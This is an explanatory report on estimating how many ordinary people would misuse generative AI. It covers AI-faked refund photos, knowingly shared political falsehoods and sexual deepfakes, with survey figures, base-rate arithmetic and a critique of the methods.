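# How common is willingness to misuse generative AI among ordinary people

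## What has to be measured before anyone can say how common misuse is

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. People can use it to deceive about as easily as for anything else, and the companies, regulators and researchers trying to limit that deception need some idea of how many people would do it. Published rates range from a few per cent to a majority, depending on the act, so a rate means little unless readers know exactly what the researchers counted.

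Discussions of misuse tend to start from one of two pictures, one of which is of a few skilled, malicious actors. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes two political influence campaigns that fit this picture. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, recounts how Russian operators used a fake identity to run a sham research institute in Latin America, and used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and, over more than a year, placed nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets.

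In the other picture, a great many ordinary people deceive when it is easy. In the same month, a Dubai café, Taho Avenue, accused a customer of using an AI-made photograph of spilled drinks to get a refund on a delivery. According to Husain, in *Dubai café says customer used AI to fake a food delivery disaster*, the customer had ordered boba, but the photograph seemed to show sago, and the writing on the cup sleeves was not the café's. The only evidence in that case is the café's account, but police have confirmed a similar one. Dataconomy's *Retailers struggle to spot AI doctored images in refund requests* (2025) describes a buyer who was detained over an AI-generated video of crabs. The seller had noticed that the crabs had the wrong number of legs and changed sex between clips.

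For a handful of organised groups, the most important thing to measure is how much damage each can do. One fake photograph of a spilled drink costs a café the price of an order, so the harm from such fakes depends on how many people send them and how often. A set of fake damage photographs could come from ordinary customers, organised groups or both. The trade publication Digiday notes that customers and professional fraudsters both used fake images to get refunds before AI made the job quicker, and Dataconomy reports that organised crime groups now automate such claims.

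### The people and the act

For estimating such a rate, an *ordinary person* is someone who acts alone, has no professional skill in deception and does not work for a state, a criminal group or a paid campaign. The definition does not consider character. *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？* (肖, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Workers' Daily, describes a man convicted of fraud by a court in Hunan province. He had used AI to fake pictures of rotten durians and other expensive fruit, collected refunds on more than 100 orders worth over 16,000 yuan, and resold the fruit, which was in good condition. If he had no accomplices and no special training, he counts as an ordinary person, even though fraud on that scale is close to a business. Anyone who publishes a rate has to decide whether to include people like him and state that decision.

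*Misuse* means knowingly using an AI tool to deceive or harm others, or to break a rule one has accepted. This definition excludes many people who contribute to a deception without knowing it. The Russian operation in Latin America, for example, recruited local staff who, according to OpenAI, did not know whom they worked for and did their research in good faith. Someone who shares a fabricated video believing it to be real is also excluded.

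Editing a picture with AI does not by itself establish misuse either. In *Покупателю может грозить до пяти лет лишения свободы*, a report by the Russian news agency Агентство «Москва», the criminal-law scholar Anastasia Ragulina considers a buyer who retouches a photograph to make a defect easier to see. She says the question of intent to steal looks different when the defect is real than when the buyer invents it. The edited pictures might look much the same, but the cases differ in whether the buyer's claim is true and whether the buyer knows it.

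*Willingness* is readiness to misuse a tool given the chance, whether or not a person has done so before. Some willing people have never had a reason to, or have never thought of it. Researchers can't observe willingness directly, so they infer it from what people say or from what they do when given an opportunity, and each method has its own errors.

Three acts often end up under one heading, and they need separate counts:

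- *Making a falsehood.* Someone uses a tool to produce a picture, recording or text that misrepresents the facts.
- *Passing on a falsehood one knows to be false.* The person who forwards a fabricated clip may never have opened an AI tool. Strictly, that is knowing deception without misuse of AI, but it still matters, because a fake that nobody forwards does little harm.
- *Hiding that AI was used.* Here the content may be entirely accurate, and the deception concerns who or what produced it. A student who hands in a chatbot's correct essay as her own, against a rule she has agreed to, is misusing the tool. Where no rule or reasonable expectation of disclosure exists, keeping quiet about AI is not misuse.

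Making a falsehood also has stages, which Ragulina sets out for the refund case under Russian law. A buyer who has only created the false photograph has not yet attempted fraud. Sending it to the seller with a demand for money may be attempted fraud, if the seller sees through it before paying. The fraud is complete once the money has left the seller's account. A survey question about having "made a fake image" therefore counts people who made one out of curiosity and deleted it. A merchant's records include only the fakes that buyers sent, and court records include only those that led to prosecution.

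The same person can also commit more than one of the three acts, for example by making a false picture, posting it, and denying having used AI. Adding the share of people who make fakes to the share who spread them counts that person twice.

### Five quantities

Even for a single act, "how common is it?" has at least five answers: how many people approve of the act, how many say they would do it, how many have ever done it, how many did it in a given period, and how many times they did it. An invented population of 1,000 adults who shop online shows how much these answers can differ. The act is trying to get a refund by sending a seller an AI-made photograph of damage that never happened. We assume for now that everybody answers truthfully.

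| Quantity | What the 1,000 people report | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Approving of the act | 240 call it acceptable, at least sometimes | 24% of people |
| Saying one would do it | 120 would, if they expected to get away with it | 12% of people |
| Having ever done it | 50 have | 5% of people |
| Having done it in the past 12 months | 20 have | 2% of people |
| Number of acts in the past 12 months | 130 fake claims, out of 1,300 refund claims in all | 10% of claims |

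All five figures describe the same people and the same kind of fraud, and the highest is twelve times the lowest. A journalist could accurately report either that nearly a quarter of shoppers condone AI refund fraud or that one in fifty committed it last year.

The groups only partly overlap. Suppose that 150 of the 240 who approve would never do it themselves; they may think that large retailers deserve it, or not care what others do. The 120 willing people then include 90 who approve and 30 who think it wrong but would do it anyway. Suppose also that 15 of the 50 who have done it regret it and would not repeat it. Then 85 people are willing but have never acted. A count of past conduct misses all of them, and they are the people most likely to matter if the tools get easier to use or sellers stop checking.

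Saying you would do something is the closest of the five to willingness, but it is still a *self-report*, meaning what people say in a survey about their own conduct. In a real population, unlike an invented one, some respondents hide what they would do, and others boast or click at random.

The gap between the share of people who have ever misused AI and the share who did so in the past year can grow over time, depending on how many new people misuse it each year. If 2% of a stable population does something each year for five years, the share who have ever done it ends up between 2%, when the same people do it every year, and 10%, when nobody does it twice. An "ever" figure for a young technology will therefore tend to rise from one survey to the next even when the yearly figure has not changed.

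### What a rate has to state

A *base rate* is the share of a stated population, or of stated requests, that has some property. A usable base rate for misuse must specify an act, a population, a period and an opportunity. "Two per cent of people misuse AI" specifies none of these. "Two per cent of adult online shoppers sent a seller an AI-faked damage photograph in the past 12 months" specifies all but the opportunity.

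Opportunity is the easiest to forget. Suppose only 250 of the 1,000 shoppers both used an image tool during the year and bought something they could plausibly complain about, and all 20 cheats come from this group. The rate among people who had the chance is then 8%, four times the 2% rate among all shoppers. The 2% rate is useful for estimating how much of this fraud is happening now. An estimate of what will happen when nearly everybody has an image tool on their phone should start from the 8% rate, and then consider whether late adopters resemble early ones.

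People's opportunity to misuse generative AI depends on whether they have the tool, how likely the trick is to work, and what happens if it fails. Some Chinese platforms let buyers claim a refund without returning the goods. Wu Shenkuo, a law professor whom 肖 interviewed, says these rules were meant to make complaints easier for consumers. He thinks the burden of proof and the review process on some platforms now favour buyers so much that they leave room for abuse. The same shoppers might cheat less on a platform where a person reviewed each doubtful claim. A rate of misuse measured on one platform therefore depends partly on that platform's rules, and a rate from an experiment depends partly on whether the researchers made cheating safe.

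### Shares of people and shares of requests

In the invented population, 2% of people produced 10% of refund claims because some of them cheated repeatedly. If fifteen of the 20 cheats send one fake claim each, four send five each, and one sends 95, the total is 130. Without the busiest cheat, the fakes fall to 35 out of 1,205 claims, or about 3%, while the share of people who cheat hardly changes. The man in Hunan, with his hundred-odd orders, shows that such people exist.

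A short formula connects the two shares. If $p$ is the share of people who misuse a service, $m$ the average number of misusing requests each of them makes, and $n$ the average number of requests of every kind per person, then the share of requests that are misuse is

$$s = \frac{p \times m}{n}.$$

For the refund claims, $p$ is 0.02, $m$ is 6.5 and $n$ is 1.3, which gives 0.10, or 10%. If each fake photograph took one request, and the 1,000 people each sent the AI tool 500 requests over the year, nearly all for recipes, emails and homework, the company that runs the tool would find misuse in 130 of 500,000 requests, or 0.026%. This rate is lower for the same conduct because people use an AI tool for many things and ask a shop for a refund only occasionally.

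Even if only a tiny share of requests are misuse, a fair number of people may be misusing the tool occasionally, and a very small group may account for a large share. Nobody can calculate $p$, the share of people who misuse the tool, from $s$, the share of requests that are misuse, without knowing how the requests are spread across people. Counting accounts only approximates counting people, since one person can open several.

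Trends have the same weakness. According to Dataconomy, Michael Reitblat, head of the fraud-detection firm Forter, said in late 2025 that AI-doctored refund claims had risen by more than 15% worldwide since the start of that year. The increase could mean that more people are cheating or that the same people are cheating more often. It could also come from the organised groups, in which case it is not evidence about ordinary people.

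Which share to use depends on the decision. A retailer estimating losses needs the number of claims and their value. A company needs to count people as well if it wants to know how many of its users would ever see a warning, or how many honest customers a new check would inconvenience for each cheat it stopped.

### Who keeps trying

A *threat model* is an explicit account of who might cause harm, by what means, how often and how badly. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) argues that people who assess AI misuse before a model's release routinely leave the "who" implicit or describe it inconsistently. Zhang, who is writing about weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, proposes describing each attacker by technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time horizon.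 The Dubai customer, if the café is right, would rank at or near the bottom on all six. None of these measures how many such people there are. That is reasonable for weapons, where a single success could be catastrophic, but an assessment of petty deception depends in large part on that number.

A *safeguard* is any measure that prevents, discourages or detects misuse, such as a warning, a refusal or an identity check. How well it works depends on how people react to it. A *casual misuser* misuses a tool only while doing so is easy and seems harmless or safe. A *determined misuser* keeps trying after a refusal, a cost or a warning.

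A casual misuser and a persistent one may look the same at first. Li Ran, who runs an online clothes shop, told 肖 about a buyer who wanted a refund because a garment did not fit. They agreed that the buyer would cut it up and keep the scraps. The buyer's photograph showed suspiciously regular, saw-toothed cuts, and the garment's bow and pattern were missing. When Li pointed out what was wrong with the picture, the buyer dropped the request at once, as a casual misuser would. The next day the buyer applied again and asked the platform to step in. Li refused, and the platform paid. Researchers who ask only whether people would send such a photograph cannot distinguish those who would give up for good after one objection from those who would try again.

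## Estimating how many people knowingly spread political falsehoods

About one American in ten tells researchers that they have knowingly passed on a false political story. Doing so usually earns them nothing, unlike sending a faked refund photograph. Most of the surveys behind that figure do not mention AI, so they do not directly measure AI misuse. They are still a reasonable starting point because the same people can spread AI-made fakes, and anyone who would never forward a lie seems unlikely to take the trouble to make one.

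### Sharing what "may be false"

Littrell, Klofstad and colleagues surveyed 2,001 American adults between 26 May and 30 June 2022 for *Who knowingly shares false political information online?* (2023). Fourteen per cent agreed or strongly agreed, on a five-point scale, that they share political information on social media "even though I believe it may be false". Survey companies recruited the respondents from paid panels, aiming to match the census on sex, age, race, education and income. The researchers excluded people who failed attention checks or finished in less than half the expected 18.6 minutes.

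Littrell and colleagues conclude that 14% of American adults claim to spread political misinformation on purpose, but the wording of the survey item doesn't support so strong a conclusion. A person can believe that a story *may* be false and still think it is probably true. Somebody who forwards an early report of a scandal with the comment "not sure about this" could honestly agree with the statement. The researchers partly concede this, writing that agreement is at best a sign of carefree disregard for the truth, which philosophers call bullshitting, and at worst an admission of lying. Only lying is knowing deception, and this one item doesn't show how many of the 14% were admitting to it.

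The 14% is a share of all 2,001 respondents, including about a quarter who apparently never post on social media and so have no opportunity to share anything. *Appendix for “Who knowingly shares false information online?”* reports that some questions were put only to respondents who said they post, and 1,482 people answered those. If the 14%, about 280 people, all post, the rate among people who post is about 19%.

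The researchers then used a regression to estimate how strongly each trait predicts agreement when the others are held constant. The two strongest predictors were a "need for chaos", measured with statements such as "I think society should be burned to the ground", and a combined score for narcissism, Machiavellianism, psychopathy and sadism. Each had a standardised coefficient of 0.18, meaning that people one standard deviation higher on the trait scored 0.18 standard deviations higher on the sharing item. The coefficients were smaller for a feeling of power when posting (0.14), paranoia (0.11), dogmatism (0.09) and religiosity (0.07).

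People who agreed were also more likely to say that they might run for office (a correlation of 0.52), that they had taken part in political violence (0.46), and that they felt warmly towards the QAnon conspiracy movement (0.45). Agreement had almost no correlation with following politics closely (0.05). This pattern could reflect a small group of aggressive activists, but respondents who ticked "agree" for every item would produce much the same one, so careless answering may explain part of the 14%.

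Party made no detectable difference. The coefficients for leaning Republican and for being conservative were both within 0.01 of zero, and strong partisans were not clearly more likely to agree than weak ones. Littrell and colleagues note that many studies of online activity have found that people on the right share more misinformation. These findings need not conflict, because a count of false stories in people's feeds includes ones they believed, while the survey item is about stories they doubted.

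The researchers defend the 14% figure by noting that it is similar to results from other surveys. In one, 14.1% of people said they told at least one big lie a day, and in another, 17.3% said they regularly engaged in "persuasive bullshitting". This is weak support, since there is no reason why three different acts should be equally common. A better argument is that people who report more lying also tend to lie more in behavioural tests. That makes the survey useful for comparing people, but it doesn't show that the 14% is accurate, because the correlation would remain even if everyone understated their lying by half.

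### How the wording changes the number

*Many Americans Believe Fake News Is Sowing Confusion* (Barthel, Mitchell and Holcomb, 2016), a Pew Research Center report, had found the same percentage six years earlier. In telephone interviews with 1,002 American adults in the first days of December 2016, 14 per cent said they had at some time shared a political news story online that they thought at the time was made up. Sixteen per cent said they had shared one that they later found out was made up. Seven per cent said they had done both, so half of those who admitted knowingly sharing a fake story had also shared one by mistake.

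The Pew result is not a replication of the 2022 result, because the questions differed. Pew asked whether people had *ever* done it, which should give a higher figure than asking about present habits. But Pew also asked about stories that people thought were invented, which should give a lower figure than asking about stories that might be false. These two differences may have cancelled out.

Buchanan, Perach and colleagues (2024), in *Individual differences in sharing false political information on social media*, used Pew's question in four studies of Americans on Prolific, a paid research panel. The share who admitted deliberately sharing false political information was 10.1%, 11.9%, 9.1% and 13.3%, or 10.5% overall (201 of about 1,900 people). None of the samples represents the country. One consisted entirely of Trump voters, and the one with the highest rate contained only 113 people,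 all of whom shared political material. The results are still close together, and researchers writing about their own surveys in The Conversation give the same figure of around one in ten.

In two of the four studies, Buchanan and colleagues also asked about the past month. The table puts their answers beside the others.

| Survey | What people admitted | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Littrell and colleagues, 2022 | Sharing political information they believe may be false | Present habit | 14% |
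| Barthel and colleagues, 2016 | Sharing a political story they thought was made up | Ever | 14% |
| Buchanan and colleagues, four samples, 2022–23 | Sharing a political story they thought was made up | Ever | 9–13% |
| Buchanan and colleagues, two samples, 2022–23 | Sharing news they knew was exaggerated | Past month | 3–5% |
| Buchanan and colleagues, two samples, 2022–23 | Sharing news they thought was made up | Past month | 2% |

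Among the same people, 10–12% had knowingly spread made-up news at some point in their lives, but only about 2% had done so within a month. That 2% was 22 people, so the true figure could easily be 1% or 3%, but the drop is clearly large.

Some of the drop comes from a second change in the question. The monthly measure is meant to capture people who shared false news without trying to correct it, while Pew's question covers anyone who shared a story they thought was made up. Somebody who posted a hoax with the warning "this is fake, don't fall for it" should therefore answer yes. Barthel and colleagues mention calling out a story as fake as a possible reason for sharing it. When Buchanan and colleagues asked 67 people why they had shared a particular story they thought was made up, fighting false information had the second-highest average rating of six motives. So an unknown part of the "one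 in ten" was trying to keep others from being deceived.

Counting people who knowingly shared exaggerated news along with those who knowingly shared made-up news raises the monthly rate in the two samples from about 2% to 6.6% and 4.6%. Chadwick's British study, *Do Tabloids Poison the Well of Social Media?*, used a combined measure of this kind. It found that the more tabloid news people shared, the more likely they were to admit sharing exaggerated or made-up news, while sharing news from broadcasters or quality newspapers had no such link. Applying a rate from a combined measure to outright fabrication would overstate how common fabrication is, perhaps threefold.

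Judging by these surveys, about 10% of people might knowingly share an invented political story at some point, and roughly 2% do so in a given month. Both figures depend on people recognising what they did, remembering it and being willing to say so.

### What people choose when they see false headlines

Experiments don't rely on people's memory. Researchers show people real headlines, some true and some false, and ask which they would share. Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2019) found that their 1,015 participants rated the true headlines as much more accurate than the false ones, but that their willingness to share did not closely follow those ratings. At first glance, this suggests that many people would share headlines they can tell are false.

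There are three possible explanations for why people share false headlines. They may be confused and believe the headline. They may be inattentive and share it because it is funny or infuriating, without considering whether it is true, although they would have doubted it if they had. The third explanation, preference, is the only one that involves knowing deception, because people know the headline is false and want to share it anyway.

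The team separated the three in the version of their research published in *Nature* in 2021 by randomly assigning people to two groups. The control group said whether they would share each headline. The other group rated each headline's accuracy before saying whether they would share it, so that nobody in that group could overlook whether it was true.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the control group would share 30 of every 100 false headlines, and the group that rated accuracy first would share 15. The researchers attribute the difference of 15 to inattention, because the groups differed only in whether they had to think about accuracy. They then sort the 15 headlines that people would still share by how those people rated them. If they rated ten as accurate, those ten count as confusion. The other five, which they rated as inaccurate but chose to share anyway, count as preference.

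In symbols, let $c$ be the rate at which the control group shares false headlines, and let $b$ and $d$ be the rates at which the accuracy group shares false headlines that its members believe and disbelieve. Then

$$\frac{c-(b+d)}{c} + \frac{b}{c} + \frac{d}{c} = 1,$$

where the terms are the shares due to inattention, confusion and preference. In the example they are 50%, 33% and 17%. The team's real results were very similar: inattention accounted for about half of the sharing of false headlines, confusion for about a third and preference for about a sixth.

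So most of the sharing that looked dishonest was not. But the estimate for preference may be too low. People who have just told a researcher that a headline is false may be embarrassed to say they would share it, even if they would happily do so in private. Some of the sharing attributed to inattention could therefore be deliberate.

The proportion of people who knowingly share falsehoods could be smaller or larger than the sixth of false shares that are made knowingly. In the example, people knowingly share 5 of every 100 false headlines they see. That could mean that 5% of people knowingly share every false headline they see, or that half of people knowingly share one in ten.

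Buchanan and colleagues used a comparable task in the study of 627 Trump voters. They showed each person five true and five false headlines, all favourable to the right, and asked whether the person would consider sharing each one. Participants then rated how likely each story was to be true. On average, they said they would or might share 0.53 false stories that they rated as likely to be untrue and 1.36 that they did not. By this measure, 28% of the sharing of false stories was deliberate, compared with the sixth that Pennycook's team found.

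The order of the questions probably explains some of the gap. Participants chose what to share before anyone asked them whether the headlines were true. Someone who agreed to share a headline without thinking, then decided it was false, counts here as a deliberate sharer but would count as inattentive in Pennycook's design. The 28% figure is also generous, because the averages add up only if "maybe" answers are counted along with "yes".

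People who admitted to deliberately sharing falsehoods in the past were only slightly more likely to choose headlines they thought were false in the experiment, with a correlation of 0.17. The two measures evidently identify largely different people.

#### Stated intentions and real posts

Posting a false story where friends, relatives and colleagues can see it puts a person's reputation at risk in a way that clicking "yes" in a survey does not. Altay, Hacquin and Mercier studied this risk in a series of experiments and found that sharing a fake story lowered other people's trust in its source. Most participants in one experiment said they would need payment to share a given fake story, even one that suited their politics, and they asked for more when their own reputation was at stake. The prospect of looking foolish or dishonest therefore discourages many ordinary people from sharing fake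 stories.

The social penalty for sharing falsehoods depends on whether anybody objects. Chadwick found that the people with the strongest motives for sharing exaggerated or made-up news were no more likely than others to be challenged by people in their networks. Casual misusers who would stop if someone complained may never hear a complaint.

Buchanan and colleagues also compared survey answers with real posts. They screened 2,999 people and invited those who shared political material and had an active public Twitter account. The analysis included only 113 people. The researchers checked up to 100 of each person's recent retweets against a database of fact-checked claims. Seventeen people, or 15%, had passed on at least one false story without trying to debunk it. They had shared 56 such stories in total, and four of them had shared half.

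The number of false stories a person had retweeted was correlated with their admissions of accidental sharing (0.23) but not with their admissions of deliberate sharing (−0.06). This weakens the case for using the "one in ten" figure as a measure of conduct, but it is far from decisive. Only 15 people in the sample had admitted deliberate sharing, and volunteers who let researchers read their posts may be more careful than most. The fact-checks also show only that a story was false, not whether the person who retweeted it knew.

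The researchers cite other work in which stated willingness to share did correlate with real sharing. That supports using experiments to find out which headlines spread more easily or which people are more likely to share them. But if 10% of survey respondents say they would share a headline, it doesn't follow that 10% of people would actually share it online.

### Why people pass on what they know is false

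People's motives for knowingly spreading political falsehoods affect both how common the behavior is and what might reduce it. For example, a warning may stop someone who shares a story because it is funny, but it may not stop someone who wants to damage an opponent. Researchers and commentators have proposed several motives, some better supported by evidence than others.

#### Partisan advantage

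In the 2022 survey of 2,001 adults, strong partisans were not detectably more likely to admit lying online, though we would expect them to be if people did so mainly to help their side. But in one sample studied by Buchanan and colleagues, the odds of admitting to knowingly sharing political falsehoods doubled with each point on a five-point scale measuring how much people said they share political material to attack or manipulate others. This effect shrank and narrowly missed statistical significance once the researchers adjusted for gender, ideology and other motives.

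When asked about one particular story, people who had knowingly shared a fake rated attack or manipulation lowest of the six motives, at 1.8 out of 5. They have an obvious reason to understate this motive. Still, hostility seems more like a trait of some people who share falsehoods than the usual reason for sharing them.

#### A wish for disorder

Need for chaos was one of the two strongest predictors in the survey by Littrell and colleagues. In their first study, Buchanan and colleagues tested 614 people and found no significant relation between need for chaos and deliberately sharing a fake, either ever or in the past month. The two samples seemed to differ greatly in how many destructive people they contained. About 14% of Littrell's 2022 national sample agreed that society should be burned to the ground, while Buchanan's Prolific sample had an average need-for-chaos score of 1.55 on a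 scale from 1 to 7, so most people in it rejected nearly every statement.

Buchanan and colleagues found a more consistent link with positive schizotypy, a set of traits that includes suspicion and magical thinking. Across five samples, people who admitted deliberately sharing false stories scored well above those who did not. But the link was much weaker when people chose among actual headlines. The researchers suggest that people with these traits may over-report having shared false stories. A desire for chaos probably motivates a few people, but these studies don't provide a reliable estimate of how many.

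#### Amusement

Entertainment has better support as a reason, with evidence from two methods. It was the top-rated reason for knowingly sharing a particular fake, at 3.4 out of 5. In the headline experiment, people who generally share politics for fun were more willing to share stories they considered untrue, although the effect was small. The Conversation reports that one participant had shared a fake story because it was "ludicrous".

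Jokes complicate the count. A false picture that every reader recognises as a joke deceives nobody, so it is not misuse, but it may fool people once someone reposts it without the context. A survey that records only whether the sharer knew the story was false will count harmless jokes together with those meant to mislead.

#### "It might as well be true"

Some people may pass on a falsehood because they think it expresses something true. The best evidence concerns what voters forgive in politicians. *When Truth Trumps Facts* (Kim, Hahl and colleagues, 2024) reports a series of online surveys in which American voters of both parties gave explicit moral justifications for statements that flagrantly ignored the facts. These voters often knew the statements were not factual, contrary to the usual theory that partisans accept their side's falsehoods because they mistake them for facts. In Civil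 Beat's *Why voters often defend political misinformation* (2024), one of the researchers explains that supporters of a president recognised that one of his statements was inaccurate but considered it important for American priorities. Voters relied more on strict accuracy when they judged a politician they disliked.

The researchers call this *partisan moral flexibility*. Ezra Zuckerman Sivan, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan, "It seems that we all do it". However, voters were less flexible about Donald Trump's claim that the 2020 election was stolen. Ethan Poskanzer, another of the researchers, suggested to the University of Colorado Boulder that this could be because Trump presented the claim as fact. A fabricated video presented as real also makes a factual claim, so voters might be less forgiving of it than of a politician's exaggeration. The surveys covered statements by politicians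 and the samples were not nationally representative, so they can't be used to estimate how many people would forgive either.

Excusing a politician's falsehood is also very different from spreading one. The closest measure of conduct comes from the headline experiment by Buchanan and colleagues. Participants were more willing to share stories they thought untrue the more strongly they held a motive the researchers call "awareness", which covers sharing things "to balance the bias in the media" and believing that people should know about secret plots. Someone with this motive may see a dubious story as a fair reply to a dishonest press. The effect was modest, though slightly larger than that of amusement, and it remained after the researchers controlled for how much political material people share in general.

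### Falsehoods made with AI

People seem about as willing to share false claims written by AI as false claims written by humans. Bashardoust, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2024), in *Comparing the willingness to share for human-generated vs. AI-generated fake news*, showed 988 Americans 20 false statements about COVID-19. Ten came from earlier research and fact-checking sites. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 wrote the other ten after the researchers asked it for incorrect statements, such as the claim that the vaccine causes infertility. Participants rated the accuracy of each statement and said whether they would share it on social media. They were willing to share 11.9% of the AI-written statements and 11.6% of the human-written ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

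The 12% is a share of answers, not of people, and a minority of participants who said yes to most statements could have produced it. It also doesn't show that anyone would knowingly spread falsehoods, because the researchers didn't tell participants until the end that the statements were false or that AI had written any of them. Many participants were fooled. On average, they rated 36% of the AI-written statements and 50% of the human-written ones as accurate. If a woman believes that a vaccine causes infertility and wants to warn her friends, her willingness to share the claim is no evidence that she would deceive anyone.

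The data allow a rough upper limit on how often people would knowingly share falsehoods. Participants did not rate the remaining 64% of AI-written statements as accurate. If belief had no influence on sharing, people would have said yes to sharing about 12% of those too, which is between 7% and 8% of all answers about AI-written statements. The real figure should be lower, because perceived accuracy and sharing had a correlation of 0.16. Even that lower figure includes answers from people who had no opinion on whether the statement was true, so the share from people who thought a statement false and would share it anyway could be quite small.

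Farooq, van Hoof and de Vreese surveyed 2,894 people in Germany, the Netherlands and Poland after the 2024 European Parliament elections about politicians' use of generative AI to create disinformation. Respondents accepted it when the disinformation dealt with issues that mattered to them and agreed with what they already believed. This resembles the moral flexibility of American voters and suggests that the use of AI does not by itself make people reject a falsehood from their own side.

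The survey measured approval, which was far more common than willingness among the invented shoppers. The gap could be wider in politics, where voters can rely on professionals to spread falsehoods. Citizens who tolerate a party's fake video may still matter a great deal, because the party then faces no penalty for it.

Reports of exposure are an even less direct measure of how many people are willing to spread falsehoods. In *Generative AI Generating Concerns*, Farooq, van den Hoogen and colleagues (2025) followed 2,929 people in the same three countries through the 2024 campaign and found that reported encounters with AI-made disinformation peaked just before the vote. A single fake could reach all of those people, so the peak might reflect many new makers or one well-timed disinformation campaign.

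Until 2024, researchers had concentrated on other questions. In *(Generative) AI and Disinformation*, Farooq and de Vreese (2025) classified 314 publications that appeared up to that year. Forty per cent dealt mainly with the effects of false content, 31% with ethics, society and regulation, and 26% with detection. They also mention a finding that people interested in politics are the most likely to share political deepfakes, meaning realistic fabricated video or audio of real people. Here too, some of those people may have believed the deepfake was real.

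None of these AI studies gives the share of a population that would make a fake of a political opponent or knowingly pass one on. The older surveys offer a provisional substitute for the sharing figure, at roughly 2% of people in a month and 10% over a lifetime, before any correction for false answers. It is harder to estimate from them how many people would make a fake. Forwarding a story somebody else has written takes one tap, while making a fake requires having the idea, opening a tool and describing the lie, which should put many casual sharers off. But amusement was the reason people rated highest for sharing a known fake, and making one with an image generator can also be fun.

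## Estimating how many people make sexual deepfakes

Between 1% and 2% of adults tell researchers that they have made a sexual deepfake, meaning a fabricated or altered sexual image, video or recording of a real person. In this report, that person has not consented unless stated otherwise. Roughly 2% to 3% say they have made, shared or threatened to share one. These are lifetime figures and have not been corrected for false answers.

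The survey evidence is better for sexual deepfakes than for any other AI misuse by ordinary people, partly because making one is a specific and deliberate act, unlike forwarding a dubious political story that the sender may half believe. There is also an identifiable victim, so researchers can ask people whether it has happened to them as well as whether they have done it. One group of researchers, including Rebecca Umbach of Google and Nicola Henry of RMIT University in Melbourne, has asked about sexual deepfakes in two large surveys.

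### Deepfakes of any kind

The share of people who have ever made a deepfake, including harmless ones, gives a rough idea of how many have used the tools. In *Behind the Deepfake*, Sippy, Enock and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,403 UK adults for the Alan Turing Institute between 31 May and 5 June 2024. About 8% said they had created a deepfake for entertainment, education or any other purpose, either by swapping faces in a photo or video or by generating or editing audio from a voice sample. This definition includes putting a friend's face on a film character, so the figure is not evidence of bad intent.

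A later survey counted sexual deepfakes separately. In April 2025 the research company Crest Advisory surveyed 1,700 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales for the police. Crest Advisory reports, in its response to a consultation by the regulator Ofcom, that 79 of them (5%) had made a deepfake of some kind. According to *Police warn of rising threat from sexual deepfakes* (2025), a press release from the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), 34% of those 79 had made a sexual deepfake of someone they knew, and 14% of someone they did not know.

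Those percentages amount to about 27 and 11 people. Of all 1,700 respondents, 1.6% had made a sexual deepfake of someone they knew. The share who had made one of anybody is between 1.6% and 2.2%, depending on how much the two groups overlap. The published categories don't mention consent, so a partner may have agreed to a few of these images. Crest Advisory matched the sample to the nation on gender, age, ethnicity and region, but warns that the survey's design makes it inappropriate to generalise from the results to the wider population.

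The drop from 8% in 2024 to 5% in 2025 can't be a real decline of that size, because anyone who had made a deepfake by 2024 had still made one by 2025. Differences in wording and sampling must explain most of the drop, and they were large enough to hide any growth in the use of the tools over that year.

### Making, sharing and threatening

For the first of the two large surveys, YouGov polled 16,693 adults in ten countries in May and June 2023. Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024) report in *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* that 1.8% had made, shared or threatened to share deepfake pornography, with a margin of error of 0.4 points either way. One per cent had made it, 1.0% had threatened to share it and 0.7% had shared it. These add up to more than 1.8% because some people had done more than one.

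The researchers first asked respondents whether they had committed any abuse involving intimate images since turning 18. Those who had done so with digitally altered images then said whether the material included a video and, if so, whether the video was a deepfake. The 1.8% therefore excludes anyone who had faked only photographs.

The estimate includes people who made a deepfake and never showed it to anyone. Umbach and Henry's team count this as abuse, just as they consider filming someone without consent to be abuse even if nobody else sees the film, but they acknowledge that others may disagree. Counting only sharing and threatening gives a figure between 1.0% and 1.7%.

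A separate set of questions in the same survey gave a lower rate of making deepfake pornography. The researchers asked these questions only of the 28% of respondents who knew at least a little about it. Of all respondents, 0.6% said they had made deepfake pornography of an ordinary person, and 0.5% said they had paid someone else to make it. These percentages count the other 72% as having done neither, so they leave out anyone who had used a "nudifying" app without ever learning the term "deepfake pornography".

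According to an abstract on Google Research's page *Rebecca Umbach*, 4.8% of the same 16,693 people had threatened to share intimate images, real or fake. That is nearly five times the share who had threatened to share a sexual deepfake video.

The group's second survey covered 7,231 adults, about 2,400 each in Australia, the UK and the US. The market research company Sago recruited them from its online panels. Hedrih (2026), in *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*, reports that 3.2% had made, shared or threatened to share an AI-generated sexual image of another person without permission. Döring and Le (2026) give the same figure in a review of the field. This time the researchers counted photographs as well as videos. In one question, they asked how many times since turning 18 the respondent had "posted, sent, or shown" a fake or altered nude or sexual image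 of another adult without permission.

A further 1.4% had done one of these things with images altered without AI, and 0.5% weren't sure whether AI was involved. Another 0.3% had threatened to share altered images that did not exist. Such threats can still terrify their targets, but they wouldn't appear in a record of images made or posted.

#### Why the pooled rate is so low

The rates in the three countries were 6.1% in the UK, 3.5% in Australia and 2.6% in the US. Their simple average is 4.1%, which is well above the pooled 3.2%. Population weighting explains the difference. With about 340 million people in the US, 69 million in the UK and 27 million in Australia, the weighted average is

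$$\frac{340 \times 2.6 + 69 \times 6.1 + 27 \times 3.5}{340 + 69 + 27} \approx 3.2.$$

Umbach and Henry's team also weighted by population when they pooled the ten countries in their first survey. The US accounts for 78% of the weight, so the 3.2% mostly reflects the American rate, raised by a much higher British one. It is a little too high for the US and much too low for the UK.

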